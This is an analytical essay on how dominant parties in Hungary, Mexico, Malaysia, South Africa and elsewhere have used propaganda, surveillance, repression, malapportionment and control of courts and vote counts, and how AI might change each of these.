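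Magyar used leaks from inside the government's communications operation to warn supporters about smears before they appeared. One warning concerned an alleged sex video of two prominent Tisza politicians, and Political Capital suggests the warning may have discouraged some pro-government outlets from making full use of the video. Journalists and experts gave similar warnings about Russian interference. Psychological research supports the idea that people resist manipulation better if they expect it. The evidence from Hungary is weaker because analysts inferred the effect from the campaign and did not test it. Magyar's warnings also depended on leaks, which might be rarer in a campaign run largely by AI.

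### The end of paid political advertising

In autumn 2025 Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the European Union, saying that a new EU transparency law was too difficult to follow. Fidesz had the most to lose. In the first nine months of that year, the party and its allies, including government agencies, had spent €9.2 million on the two companies' platforms, or 87% of all Hungarian political ad spending there.

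Fidesz-linked advertisers got round the ban by relaunching ads as soon as Meta removed them, or by hiding their message in fiction. In one cartoon, a fox warned the animals on the banks of the river Tisza about a new property tax. AI-generated videos seemed to get past the filters more easily than other political content. "Not Our War", a Facebook page with only a few hundred followers, ran 380 ads for such videos. Opposition parties also broke the ban. EDMO reports that they and Fidesz together placed 457 political ads in the first six weeks of 2026.

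Still, most paid political ads disappeared, and Fidesz could not make up for them by posting more. It published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms, but between mid-January and mid-March the fifty most popular Facebook posts from Magyar and his party drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, while the fifty most popular from Orbán and Fidesz drew 2.8 million. Urbán thinks the ban's importance is hard to overestimate. Krekó agrees that it mattered but notes that in 2024 Fidesz spent more on online advertising than anyone else in Europe and still did worse than it had hoped.

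The ban was also a check that Fidesz did not control. Two American companies imposed it in response to an EU law that Hungary's parliament had not implemented. A government with more power over the platforms might have kept its ads while its opponents lost theirs.

### Did Fidesz deceive itself?

The think tank Political Capital argues that Fidesz came to believe its own propaganda. One Fidesz politician admitted after the election, "We deceived ourselves". For years the party had told voters that Orbán was uniquely competent and that the opposition could never win. Government-aligned pollsters such as Nézőpont kept reporting large Fidesz leads before the election. In the think tank's view, these polls reassured party leaders when they should have been changing their strategy.

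There is some evidence against this. Bleyer-Simon thinks Fidesz used more extreme methods because it feared losing, and a party certain of victory would have had little reason to forge its opponent's programme. Medián's polls, which were less favourable to Fidesz, were also public. Probably some people in the party saw the danger while many others preferred the more favourable polls. AI could analyse public opinion faster than any polling institute, but this would not have helped leaders who chose their analysts because they gave good news.

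Political Capital and the other main analysts are Hungarian critics of Fidesz. The EU, which was in a long dispute with Orbán's government, paid for much of the research. ODIHR independently confirms the biased coverage and the AI videos, but the explanations for the defeat come mostly from these critics.

Before a Fidesz congress on 13 June, Orbán published an analysis of the defeat that named a coordinated attack by four hostile "corps" as the decisive factor. *Orbán Viktor a választási vereségről* (Székely, 2026) lists them as the network of the financier George Soros, Brussels, the Ukrainians and multinational companies. The analysis also cited economic difficulties and a cultural factor (Teraz.sk, *Orbán analyzoval prehru Fideszu vo voľbách pred zjazdom strany*, 2026). At the congress, Orbán blamed "algorithms directed from abroad" (Népszava, *Orbán Viktor*, 2026). He also accepted responsibility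 for the defeat, and the delegates re-elected him as leader. RTL's *A vereség ellenére újraválasztották Orbán Viktort* (2026) reports that several delegates criticised the constant confrontation with Ukraine and the party's failure to face up to corruption.

Orbán and his critics therefore agree that the economy hurt Fidesz. Foreign companies did take away the party's paid advertising, but that is different from directing algorithms against it. Before the vote, the government accused the EU and Ukraine of interfering, but ODIHR found that it had presented no public evidence. TikTok removed one network of fake accounts in Ukraine that attacked politicians including Orbán, and another in Hungary that attacked Tisza. Each network had fewer than 50,000 followers.

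### How far one case goes

Hungary's dominant party had friendly television, far more money and plenty of AI-generated video, and still lost badly. This doesn't prove that such videos never matter. In a fake recording that appeared before Slovakia's 2023 election, the leader of one of the two largest parties seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost by almost five points, although the last polls had put it within about a point and a half of its rival. Polls are often wrong by that much, so the recording may have changed nothing, but a few points would matter more in a race that close than in Hungary.

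The Hungarian election also did not test AI in welfare, policing and administration, where it might help an incumbent most. ODIHR received credible reports of pressure on poor voters, including many Roma, through public-works jobs and social services. These are old methods of patronage, and AI is not known to have been used in them.

### A new government with the same majority

Tisza now holds the two-thirds majority that Fidesz used to entrench itself, but officials chosen under Fidesz still hold important posts. For example, the seven members parliament elected to the National Election Commission have terms until September 2031. Such officials may obstruct the changes voters asked for if they stay, but replacing them with the new government's own choices would repeat what Fidesz did.

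In its first hundred days, the government reshaped the Constitutional Court and the judiciary, began to restructure public broadcasting and set up an agency to recover stolen public assets. It has promised a new constitution, with public participation and a referendum. Hispán recommends open, merit-based selection for election commissions, with safeguards to stop one party from dominating them. This would let the government replace Fidesz's appointees without simply installing its own.

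The electoral system will be a harder test, because Tisza now benefits from it. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), which counts the votes on a different basis, reports that Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 71% of the seats. A more proportional system would make it easier for voters to remove Tisza and for Fidesz to return.

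## Watching and punishing opponents

While opposition leader Péter Magyar toured Hungary for two years, Fidesz neither jailed him nor kept him off the ballot. Authoritarian dominant parties treated their opponents more harshly, but most also usually avoided mass arrests. Repression costs money, turns bystanders into opponents and can drive challengers out of the elections that give the party its claim to rule. It also requires the government to know whom to punish, which used to take many spies. AI changes this last constraint on repression more than the others.

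### Two carrots, then a stick

Scholars of the PRI used to sum up its method as two carrots, then a stick. The party offered critics a job or a concession, then perhaps a better one, and used force on those who kept refusing. Soldiers killed student protesters in Mexico City in October 1968. Luis Echeverría, who became president two years later, freed jailed student leaders, raised university budgets and gave government jobs to many young critics.

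Some of the other opponents took up arms, and Mexico's Federal Security Directorate (DFS), a secret police force under the interior ministry, pursued them. It tapped telephones, placed informers in universities and unions, and tortured suspects. The country's human rights commission later examined 532 disappearances, mostly from the 1970s, and held state agents responsible for at least 275.

The PRI used repression sparingly only by comparison with harsher regimes. *Rethinking Democracy* describes the party's repression of opposition leaders and activists as systematic, while Greene calls repression in such regimes occasional. Both can be right if the government harmed a small share of the population but regularly harmed people who organised against it.

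In October 1987, Malaysian police arrested an initial 106 people under the Internal Security Act, including the opposition leader Lim Kit Siang, activists and a few members of the ruling coalition. The Act let the police hold a person for sixty days without trial, after which a minister could order two years' detention and renew it. Mahathir's government said it was preventing racial violence after angry rallies about Chinese-language schools. It released most of the detainees within months and the last two, Lim and his son, in April 1989. The government never banned Lim's party, which won 20 seats at the 1990 election, only four fewer than in 1986.

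### Mexico's election without an opponent

In 1976 the PRI's presidential candidate, José López Portillo, had no legal opponent. The Communist Party was illegal. Its candidate, the union leader Valentín Campa, ran anyway and received nearly a million votes, which did not count, according to WordDisk's *1979 Mexican legislative election*.

Repression explains the left's absence from this election better than the right's, though Greene treats the election as a case of repression that went too far. The conservative PAN was legal, and the police did not keep it off the ballot. Time reported during the campaign that the party had failed to agree on a candidate. Its members were quarrelling partly over whether to take part in elections they could not win, so the PRI's advantages contributed to the PAN's absence.

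The PRI gained little from winning unopposed. *Political Change and Political Reform in an Authoritarian Regime* gives several reasons for the reform that followed in 1977. The events of 1968 had damaged the government's legitimacy, and new opposition groups had no place in the electoral system. Leaders also worried that the PRI's organisation was decaying because it had so little competition. The reform let the Communists register and reserved a quarter of lower-house seats for smaller parties.

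A dominant party therefore has a reason to keep what people personally lose by opposing it (c in Greene's model) low enough that challengers don't give up. More accurate surveillance might help by letting the party punish a few organisers and leave everyone else alone.

### The price of knowing whom to arrest

According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020), a government that can't tell radical opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has two expensive options. It can arrest people widely, which hurts the economy and creates new enemies, or it can fund welfare and public services for everyone so that moderates don't join the radicals. Once it can identify the radicals, arresting them costs less than pleasing the whole population.

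Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town of 100,000 people contains 100 committed opponents. Giving every resident a $10 benefit costs $1 million, and each arrest costs $5,000. If every arrest catches a real opponent, the police can detain all 100 for $500,000. If only one arrest in five catches a real opponent, they need 500 arrests at a total of $2.5 million, and the families of 400 innocent people have a new grievance. Detaining all the opponents costs less than the benefit if more than half of the arrests catch a real opponent.

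In the past, that kind of accuracy took an enormous staff. East Germany's Stasi, probably the most thorough secret police of its time, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 150,000 informers. At the same rate, Mexico would have needed around 360,000 full-time employees in the late 1970s. Its security agency, the DFS, had a few thousand at most, enough to follow guerrillas, union leaders and rivals inside the PRI, but not ordinary voters.

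### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can replace some of this labour comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. They compared prefectures (usually a city and its surroundings) quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

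It is harder to show that these purchases reduced later protests, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. They worked out which local conditions made protest more likely when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Then they tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI:

U = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(W × A) + other factors

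U is unrest, A is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter, and W is how far the weather favoured protest, all in standard deviations. In the basic version, β₂ is 0.92 and β₃ is −0.23. This means that a one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where the police had an average amount of facial recognition, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, where they had one standard deviation more.

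Surveillance cameras alone did not reduce the effect of the weather, but cameras and facial recognition together cut it by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

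The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in the basic version, though it meets it in some others. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China is stable mainly because of AI. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that the Communist Party still depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, and that protests continue.

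Other research on surveillance and protest in China has produced inconsistent results. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, attributes this partly to researchers not distinguishing visible cameras from software that identifies people. The finding that cameras alone did nothing fits this explanation. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people also obey less as they get used to being watched.

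### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

Xu tested his theory on an earlier system, the Golden Shield Project, which combined population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels and stations. If a known petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who went to stop the trip.

About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu compared counties in the two groups before and after 2005. Security spending rose 11.6% more in the early group, or 3.6% more by a method that probably understates the effect. A second phase brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties and districts. Each pilot area arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all areas, so the number nearly doubled. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties that had surveillance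 systems early than in other counties.

Better information led local governments to spend more on security, because repression achieved more for the money. A ruling party that bought AI to save on police might end up spending more on security too. But the effect on arrests may not last, since by 2017 the pilot areas had no more political prisoners than other areas. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. His spending data end in 2007, so that part of the study is more about databases than AI.

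### Spyware and cameras where parties compete

Several governments that face real challengers have used digital surveillance against them. Under Enrique Peña Nieto, the PRI president from 2012 to 2018, Mexican agencies used Pegasus, Israeli spyware that takes over a phone and copies its messages, calls and location. In 2017 researchers found attempts to infect the phones of journalists, anti-corruption campaigners and senior PAN politicians. A list of possible targets' phone numbers that leaked in 2021 included those of at least fifty people close to the opposition leader Andrés Manuel López Obrador, although a number's presence on the list doesn't prove that the phone was hacked.

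López Obrador won the 2018 election by about thirty points. Researchers later found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and of his government's senior human rights official, so the change of party did not end the spying.

Krzysztof Brejza ran the main opposition campaign in Poland's 2019 election. Researchers found that his phone had been hacked with Pegasus spyware 33 times that year. State television broadcast altered versions of his messages. The ruling party won that election but lost the next one.

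The New York Times reported in 2016 that the maker of the spyware Pegasus charged $650,000 to hack ten phones, plus $500,000 for installation. The buyer then needed people to read the messages and listen to the calls. AI can now do most of that work in many languages and summarise a rival's campaign plans every morning. Hacking each phone still costs money, so this method remains practical for watching hundreds of people, but not millions.

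Cameras cover more people but reveal less about each of them. Uganda has had the same president since 1986, and opposition candidates run for office at some risk. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the Ugandan government used Huawei's facial recognition against critics after anti-government protests and explored linking the system to the tax and immigration authorities.

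*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by police, armies and local governments in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Moscow's metro presented its facial recognition system, Sfera, as a convenient way to pay, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. They also preemptively arrested past protesters before public holidays.

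Sania and colleagues found similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, including exemptions for the police, safeguards that staff ignored, and the use of ordinary administrative data for policing. They conclude that regime type does not determine whether AI enables authoritarian practices. But they looked only for features that make abuse easier and left protective features for later research, so they can't show that elections and courts make little difference. Their Amsterdam case suggests that these institutions do matter. The city abandoned a system for detecting welfare fraud after audits found bias, and it was the only one of the six systems in the study that officials formally dismantled.

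Challengers gain much less from AI here than they do in campaigning. They can use it to check their phones for spyware. In 2020 an activist demonstrated software that he said could identify masked riot police in Belarus. But challengers have no national photo database and no power to arrest anyone.

### When people hide what they think

Some political scientists expect surveillance to make rulers worse informed, because people who fear a ruler stop telling him the truth. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) traces this idea to Ronald Wintrobe. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) applies it to AI, which learns from what people say and what officials report. Both sources become less reliable when the wrong answer can ruin a career.

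The error can even make rising discontent look like falling discontent. Suppose 60% of citizens dislike the government and one in three of them says so online. The government's software measures 20% discontent. A year later 75% dislike the government, but new cameras and arrests have frightened people, and only one in five of those who dislike it says so online. The software now measures 15%, and the government believes it is becoming more popular.

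The political scientist Eddie Yang tested how training data affects AI censorship. As Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. Training a censorship model on more censored posts barely improved it, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly, because those posts contained criticism that people no longer wrote on Weibo. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* adds that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises, when the government most needs accurate censorship.

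### Can better models solve the problem?

Yang argued in 2024 that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, agree and add an argument about false alarms. In their example, ten people in a population of a million are real threats. A system that is 99% accurate finds nearly all of them but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If the government raises the threshold for flagging someone, it misses more real threats.

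This is a strong objection to 99% accuracy, but a weaker one to AI in general, because the false-alarm rate can fall. With the same ten threats and a 99% chance of catching each:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged by mistake | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

A government could also have AI recheck each alarm before sending an officer. This would help only if the second check used new evidence, such as private messages, instead of repeating the first system's mistakes.

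Better models probably solve part of Yang's problem too. Today's models were trained on a lot of uncensored writing, so they can recognise criticism that nobody dares to post in their own country. They still can't detect opinions that people never express, and officials can give false reports to a model as easily as they gave them to ministers.

Spyware avoids some of this self-censorship, because people write more honestly when they think nobody is reading. But to deter opponents, a government has to let them know it is watching, and then they become more careful about what they write.

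Surveillance also does little against very large crowds. Iran installed street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian note that millions joined protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026, which the regime survived by shooting protesters.

### What contested elections change

The Chinese studies measure street protests and arrests in a country where no opposition party can win national power. Under a dominant party, opponents mostly operate legally and their leaders appear on the ballot, so the ruling party doesn't need AI to find them. Opposition supporters are also common. If they make up 40% of voters, false alarms are a much smaller problem in searching for them than in searching for ten people in a million, but the government can't arrest that many voters.

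The shift from benefits to arrests that Xu found should also be weaker where a party has to win elections, because it needs those benefits to attract votes. His theory is explicitly about stable dictatorships.

Hidden opinions may also be less of a problem for a dominant party, which is bad for challengers. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, an article Yang co-wrote, argues that data from democracies can improve the AI that authoritarian governments use for repression. A dominant party with a partly free press has such data at home. Its surveillance might therefore work best while it represses little, and get worse as people learn to keep quiet.

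AI surveillance would probably help a ruling party most against its own members. Officials who leak documents and politicians who plan to leave are few and hard to find, but many use government phones and computers. Mahathir and Muhyiddin had to talk to potential allies before they founded a party. If Najib had known about every such conversation, he could have bought off or threatened those allies one at a time. No study has shown a dominant party using AI this way, but the DFS spied on PRI politicians without it.

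Courts can limit surveillance and detention if the government obeys them. In March 1988 a Malaysian judge freed Karpal Singh, an opposition lawyer detained the previous October, but the police arrested him again within hours. The next year parliament barred judges from reviewing the grounds for such detentions. In South Africa, the state tapped the phone of Sam Sole, an investigative journalist. In 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the surveillance law, partly because it did not require the state to tell people afterwards that it had listened to them. The court also found that the state had no legal authority for bulk interception.

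An international court has less power than a domestic one to restrain a government. Moscow's metro cameras helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a one-man protest in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court.

People can't challenge secret surveillance in court until somebody discovers it. In Mexico and Poland, outside researchers examined the phones and journalists published the results, in Mexico's case a year before a presidential election. Exposing the surveillance would be much harder if the government also controlled the main news outlets.

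Knowing the election date helps both sides. Police can time a few days' detention to do the most damage. For example, they could hold the volunteers who collect tally sheets at polling stations, as volunteers for Venezuela's opposition did in 2024. But election day also lets frightened citizens express an opinion in secret. Friendly pollsters had reported large leads for Fidesz, and the party learned the real figures when officials counted the votes.

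## Bending electoral rules, courts and election commissions

In many dominant-party regimes, the ruling party controlled the officials who counted the votes. It could also draw the electoral districts and choose the judges who heard complaints.

### Malaysia's unequal districts

In Malaysia's 2013 election, the ruling Barisan Nasional coalition won 133 of the 222 seats with 47.38% of the vote. The main opposition coalition won 50.87% but only 89 seats, according to the constitutional-law blog I-CONnect. Much of the difference came from malapportionment, or unequal numbers of voters per seat. The smallest district, Putrajaya, had about 15,700 voters and the largest, Kapar, about 145,000, so a vote in Putrajaya counted for roughly nine times as much.

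The Australian news site Crikey worked out how many people had voted in the average district that each side won. The rest of the table follows from its figures:

| | Seats the government won | Seats the opposition won |
|---|---|---|
| Number of seats | 133 | 89 |
| Average votes cast per seat | 38,760 | 66,233 |
| All votes cast in these seats | 5.16 million | 5.89 million |
| Share of the national total | 46.7% | 53.3% |
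| Share of seats | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| Seats if all districts were equally large | 104 | 118 |

The last row assumes that each area would still have elected the same side. On that assumption, unequal districts gave the government about 29 extra seats and turned a minority into a comfortable majority.

The government defended itself by arguing that Malaysia's constitution allows rural votes to count for more because rural districts are harder to serve. Ostwald (2014) tested this by comparing districts with similar population density and similar shares of Malay and other indigenous voters. Opposition districts still had roughly 20,000 more voters than government ones. Some of this gap may not have been deliberate. The government had last redrawn the map in 2003, and suburbs that grew quickly after that may have turned to the opposition for other reasons.

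But the ruling coalition had written the rules that made such gaps legal. Washida (2019), in *Manufacturing legislative dominance*, describes three constitutional amendments:

- In 1962 the election commission lost the power to draw districts. It could only recommend a map to the prime minister, who could change it before a simple majority of the lower house approved it. The amendment also let rural districts be half the size of urban ones, where the old limit had been 15% above or below the average.
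- In 1973 the coalition removed the limit on size altogether.
- In 1983 it dropped the duty to review boundaries every ten years and allowed itself to redraw districts whenever the number of seats changed.

Washida also argues that a dominant party draws maps differently from a party in an even contest. Suppose 100 voters live in five districts of 20. If each party has 50 supporters, the party drawing the map can put 18 opponents and two of its own in one district and win each of the other four by 12 to 8. If it has 60 supporters, it can win all five by 12 to 8. For most of its rule, Barisan Nasional won around 60% of the vote and turned it into the two-thirds of seats it needed to amend the constitution again.

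According to New Mandala, a party could in theory win a parliamentary majority in Malaysia with 16.5% of the vote, presumably by narrowly winning the smallest districts and getting no votes anywhere else. No real party's support is distributed that way. The ruling coalition redrew the map again in March 2018 but lost the election that May.

### The count in Mexico in 1988

Mexico's interior ministry ran the 1988 presidential election, and the PRI had a majority on all 300 district councils that added up the votes. At each polling station, officials counted the ballots and wrote the result on a tally sheet. Any party representatives present signed it and received a carbon copy. The sheets then went to the district council, and a 1987 law allowed the council to change the figures from any polling station.

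On election night, early results showed the PRI losing badly in and around Mexico City and only narrowly ahead of Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas overall. The ministry stopped publishing results and blamed overloaded telephone lines. President Miguel de la Madrid admitted in his memoirs that he had ordered the interruption. The district councils added up the official results four days after the vote. Opposition representatives in one Puebla district said that a secretary added a zero to the PRI's totals as an official read them out, so that 73 votes became 730.

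The political scientist Francisco Cantú later photographed the surviving sheets, from more than 53,000 polling stations. He labelled 1,050 of them by hand, half with suspicious changes such as crossed-out or inserted numbers, and used these to train image-recognition software. The software found alterations on about 30% of all sheets, or some 16,000. On sheets with known labels, it recognised 85% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the clean ones. Correcting for both errors gives

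(0.30 − 0.07) / (0.85 − 0.07) ≈ 0.29

so the mistakes almost cancel out. The real error could be larger, because Cantú chose especially clear examples of alteration for training and testing. But when he ran the software on sheets from Mexico's much cleaner 2015 election, it flagged only 5%.

The changes also favoured the PRI. On altered sheets, the median vote share was 65% for its candidate, Carlos Salinas, and 10% for Cárdenas, who had 33% on clean sheets. Alterations were more common where no opposition representative had signed the sheet, and in states whose governors had experience of winning elections.

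It is therefore well established that the government deliberately hid the early results and that officials altered a great many sheets, but nobody has established that Cárdenas won. Salinas's official lead was about 3.7 million votes out of 19 million. To create that lead only by adding votes to the 16,000 altered sheets, officials would have needed about 230 false votes on each, which seems too many when the average sheet nationwide recorded only about 360 votes in total. But officials could also have taken votes away from Cárdenas, and the software could not detect stuffed ballot boxes or completely replaced sheets. A recount is impossible because the government destroyed the ballots in 1992.

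### The removal of Malaysia's chief judge

In the same year Mahathir faced a lawsuit that could have ended his career as Malaysia's prime minister. Supporters of Razaleigh, his rival in UMNO's 1987 leadership election, asked the High Court to annul the result. In February 1988 the judge instead declared UMNO itself an illegal organisation, and they appealed. The *Report of the Panel of Eminent Persons*, which six senior lawyers and retired judges published in 2008, gives the dates of what followed:

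1. On 18 March Mahathir presented a constitutional amendment that took away the courts' general judicial power and left them only the powers that parliament granted.
2. On 26 March the head of the judiciary, Salleh Abas, wrote to the king on behalf of the judges to complain about Mahathir's attacks on them.
3. On 23 May Salleh scheduled the UMNO appeal for 13 June before nine judges, every member of the Supreme Court who was eligible to hear it.
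4. On 25 May Mahathir advised the king to suspend Salleh, citing the letter, two speeches and an adjourned case. The king agreed the same day.
5. On 27 May the acting head of the judiciary, Abdul Hamid Omar, cancelled the hearing.
6. On 11 June Mahathir named a tribunal of six to judge Salleh, with Abdul Hamid in the chair. It completed its hearing in two days.
7. On 2 July five Supreme Court judges ordered the tribunal not to submit its report. The king suspended all five within days, and the tribunal reported anyway.

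Salleh lost his post in August, and two of the five judges lost theirs later that year. The remaining judges dismissed the UMNO appeal.

Mahathir said the king had told him to act because of the letter. The Panel of Eminent Persons (2008) concluded that the removals were unconstitutional, and considered the two days between the scheduling of the appeal and Mahathir's advice strong evidence of bad faith. The panel worked for the Malaysian Bar and other organisations that had called for a review, so it was not a neutral court. But the dates and the choice of a chairman who stood to take over Salleh's job are hard to explain away.

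Abdul Hamid did inherit it. Faruqi (2018), in *30th Anniversary of the 1988 Judicial Crisis*, argues that he and the government then filled the higher courts with compliant judges, and that the effects still showed thirty years later in rulings on malapportionment and disputed elections. A judicial appointments commission created in 2009 could only advise the prime minister, who often ignored it. Some judges resisted. In 2017 and 2018, for example, Malaysia's highest court reasserted its powers in rulings despite the 1988 amendment.

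### Why South Africa was different

In *Elections*, the South African constitutional lawyer de Vos (2013) warned that control of the election body would often be the "first prize" for a dominant party willing to abuse its position. The ANC never gained control of the election body or the Constitutional Court, even though its deployment committee recommended candidates for judgeships.

The appointment rules are part of the reason. A panel led by the chief justice shortlists election commissioners, and parliament can remove one only after a special Electoral Court recommends it. The president has to choose Constitutional Court judges from a list drawn up by a commission of judges, lawyers and politicians. These judges serve a single long term, so they don't need the government to reappoint them. Mahathir, by contrast, chose both the charges against Salleh and the people who heard them.

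Rules alone can't fully explain this, because after 2004 the ANC had the two-thirds majority it needed to change most of the constitution. It also had little to gain from changing the electoral rules, since unequal districts would not have helped it under South Africa's proportional system and it won between 62% and 70% of the vote in its first five national elections. By the time it could plausibly lose, it no longer had a two-thirds majority, and the Constitutional Court and the election commission both had a record of independence to defend. An I-CONnect column on a 2018 ruling about party funding suggests that the court may have begun to shift its position once the ANC looked beatable.

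The commission has made serious mistakes. In 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled that by-elections in the town of Tlokwe, where former ANC councillors had run against the party, were not free and fair because the commission had registered voters in the wrong wards. According to the Centre for Human Rights, the court has also overruled parliament, requiring it to open national elections to independent candidates.

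In 2024 South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld the Electoral Commission's decision to bar Jacob Zuma from parliament. In *ConCourt stamps Zuma's ticket to political wilderness, throws MK into uncharted waters*, Grootes (2024) saw major consequences for the commission and for one of its members, whom Zuma's party had accused of bias. But the commission has not always done what the ANC wants. Polity reports that in October 2026, before municipal elections, the ANC was appealing against the commission in the Electoral Court.

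### What limited these methods

Most of this did not require great legal skill. The charges against Salleh were weak, and one was that he had changed his mind about retiring. Drawing electoral districts depended more on skill and time, because the boundaries had to still favour the party several years later.

Visible traces of tampering were a greater problem. The Mexican tally sheets had crossed-out numbers and changes of ink, and some districts reported tens of thousands more votes for president than for congress, although every voter received both ballots. People could also object. Opposition representatives in Mexico kept carbon copies of the sheets, and five Malaysian judges tried to stop the tribunal. These objections failed because the PRI could outvote its opponents on every district council and Mahathir could get the judges suspended.

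### Maps and laws in 2025 and 2026

Experts could draw partisan maps quickly before today's AI existed. Call the Map's *The House Always Wins* (2026) quotes emails from September 2011, when an aide to the Speaker of the US House of Representatives asked for a late change to Ohio's congressional map to move one company's headquarters into another district. A mapmaker agreed eight minutes later.

The best-documented recent use of AI in drawing a partisan map is in California, where the demographer Paul Mitchell drew a new congressional map in 2025 to win more seats for the Democrats, in response to a Republican map in Texas. Wang (2026), in *AI Is Already In the Redistricting Fight*, reports that the work took three weeks, when it can take six months. Mitchell drew the map himself and used AI to check, for example, whether his drafts split more cities than necessary or contained fewer Democratic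 districts than they could. AI may also help parties avoid spreading their supporters so thinly across districts that they lose seats they expected to win.

Legislatures and courts still decided which maps took effect. By September 2026, nine American states had new congressional districts after President Trump urged Republicans to redraw them (Lieb, 2026, *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections*). Florida's legislature adopted its governor's map two days after receiving it. But the US Supreme Court made Missouri keep its 2024 map. Virginia's top court threw out a Democratic amendment that would have allowed a map expected to widen the party's lead in the state's US House seats from 6–5 to 10–1 (Pirate Wires, 2026).

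AI is also used in lawmaking, so far with mixed results. Congressional staff use chatbots to draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A person who has advised the House's bill-drafting office says its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Typical errors include definitions that leave out Washington, D.C., and wrong references to existing laws. Neither chamber of Congress is known to have voted on a bill written entirely by AI.

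These errors will probably become rarer as models improve. A ruling party could then draft a 500-page reform overnight and hide a change to the election commission in it. The party would still need the votes to pass the reform, and drafting has rarely delayed parties that had enough votes, as Fidesz showed in Hungary after 2010. The United Arab Emirates, which has no elected opposition, hopes that AI will let it issue laws up to 70% faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. But the government said it had already updated 90% of its federal laws while still building the system (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi*).

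### Appointees, voter lists and lawsuits

Other uses of AI against courts and election bodies are still predictions. A government could have AI read everything a judicial candidate has written and estimate how loyal they would be. Salleh's suspension shows why this might fail. In the period before it, he had taken part in only one ruling against the government, and in March 1988 he had helped dismiss an opposition leader's lawsuit over a motorway contract. A model trained on his judgments would probably have rated him safe, but if the panel is right, Mahathir was worried by Salleh's decision about how many judges should hear one case.

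A ruling party could also use AI to challenge voter registrations in bulk. In December 2020 the activist group True the Vote used ordinary software to challenge about 364,000 registrations in Georgia by comparing voter lists with change-of-address records, but most counties rejected the challenges. AI could write a separate, plausible complaint about each voter. If officials spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 complaints, they would need more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. An independent commission could demand real evidence before it opened a case, but one that the party controlled could accept the complaints just before an election, when voters had no time to reply.

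Lawsuits can exhaust opponents in a similar way. Singapore's leaders won defamation cases that bankrupted the opposition politician J. B. Jeyaretnam in 2001, and he lost his seat in parliament as a result. With AI, a ruling party could sue hundreds of activists while paying little more than the court fees. Challengers may gain more from AI than the ruling party does, because it can draft a defence for someone who can't afford a lawyer. But a good defence helps only if the judge is willing to rule against the government.

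### Testing maps and counts

Computers have already helped challengers defeat a partisan map. Utah's voters approved limits on such maps in 2018, but in October 2025 the Republican legislature adopted one that favoured its own party in all four districts. The political scientist Jowei Chen tested it for the plaintiffs. His method works roughly like this:

1. Write down the neutral rules, such as equal population, compact districts and few divided cities.
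2. Have a computer draw thousands of maps that follow these rules and ignore how people vote.
3. Use past election results to count how many districts each party would win on every map.
4. See where the legislature's map falls among them.

The Daily Beast reports that Utah's map created more Republican districts than 99.94% of the neutral maps simulated for comparison. The result depends on the legal criteria used to generate the simulated maps, so a state with different criteria needs a new set.

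Utah's legislature also tried to control how electoral maps were tested, passing a law that made one statistical measure decisive although voters had asked for the best available methods (Utah Third District Court, 2025). The court blocked both the law and the legislature's map, and chose a map submitted by the plaintiffs. A federal court later let that map stand, according to the League of Women Voters' *VICTORY*.

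Researchers are also trying to use AI to draw fairer maps. *Agentmandering* (2025) does this with rival language models, one for each party. But a ruling party that benefits from the existing map would have to agree to such a procedure.

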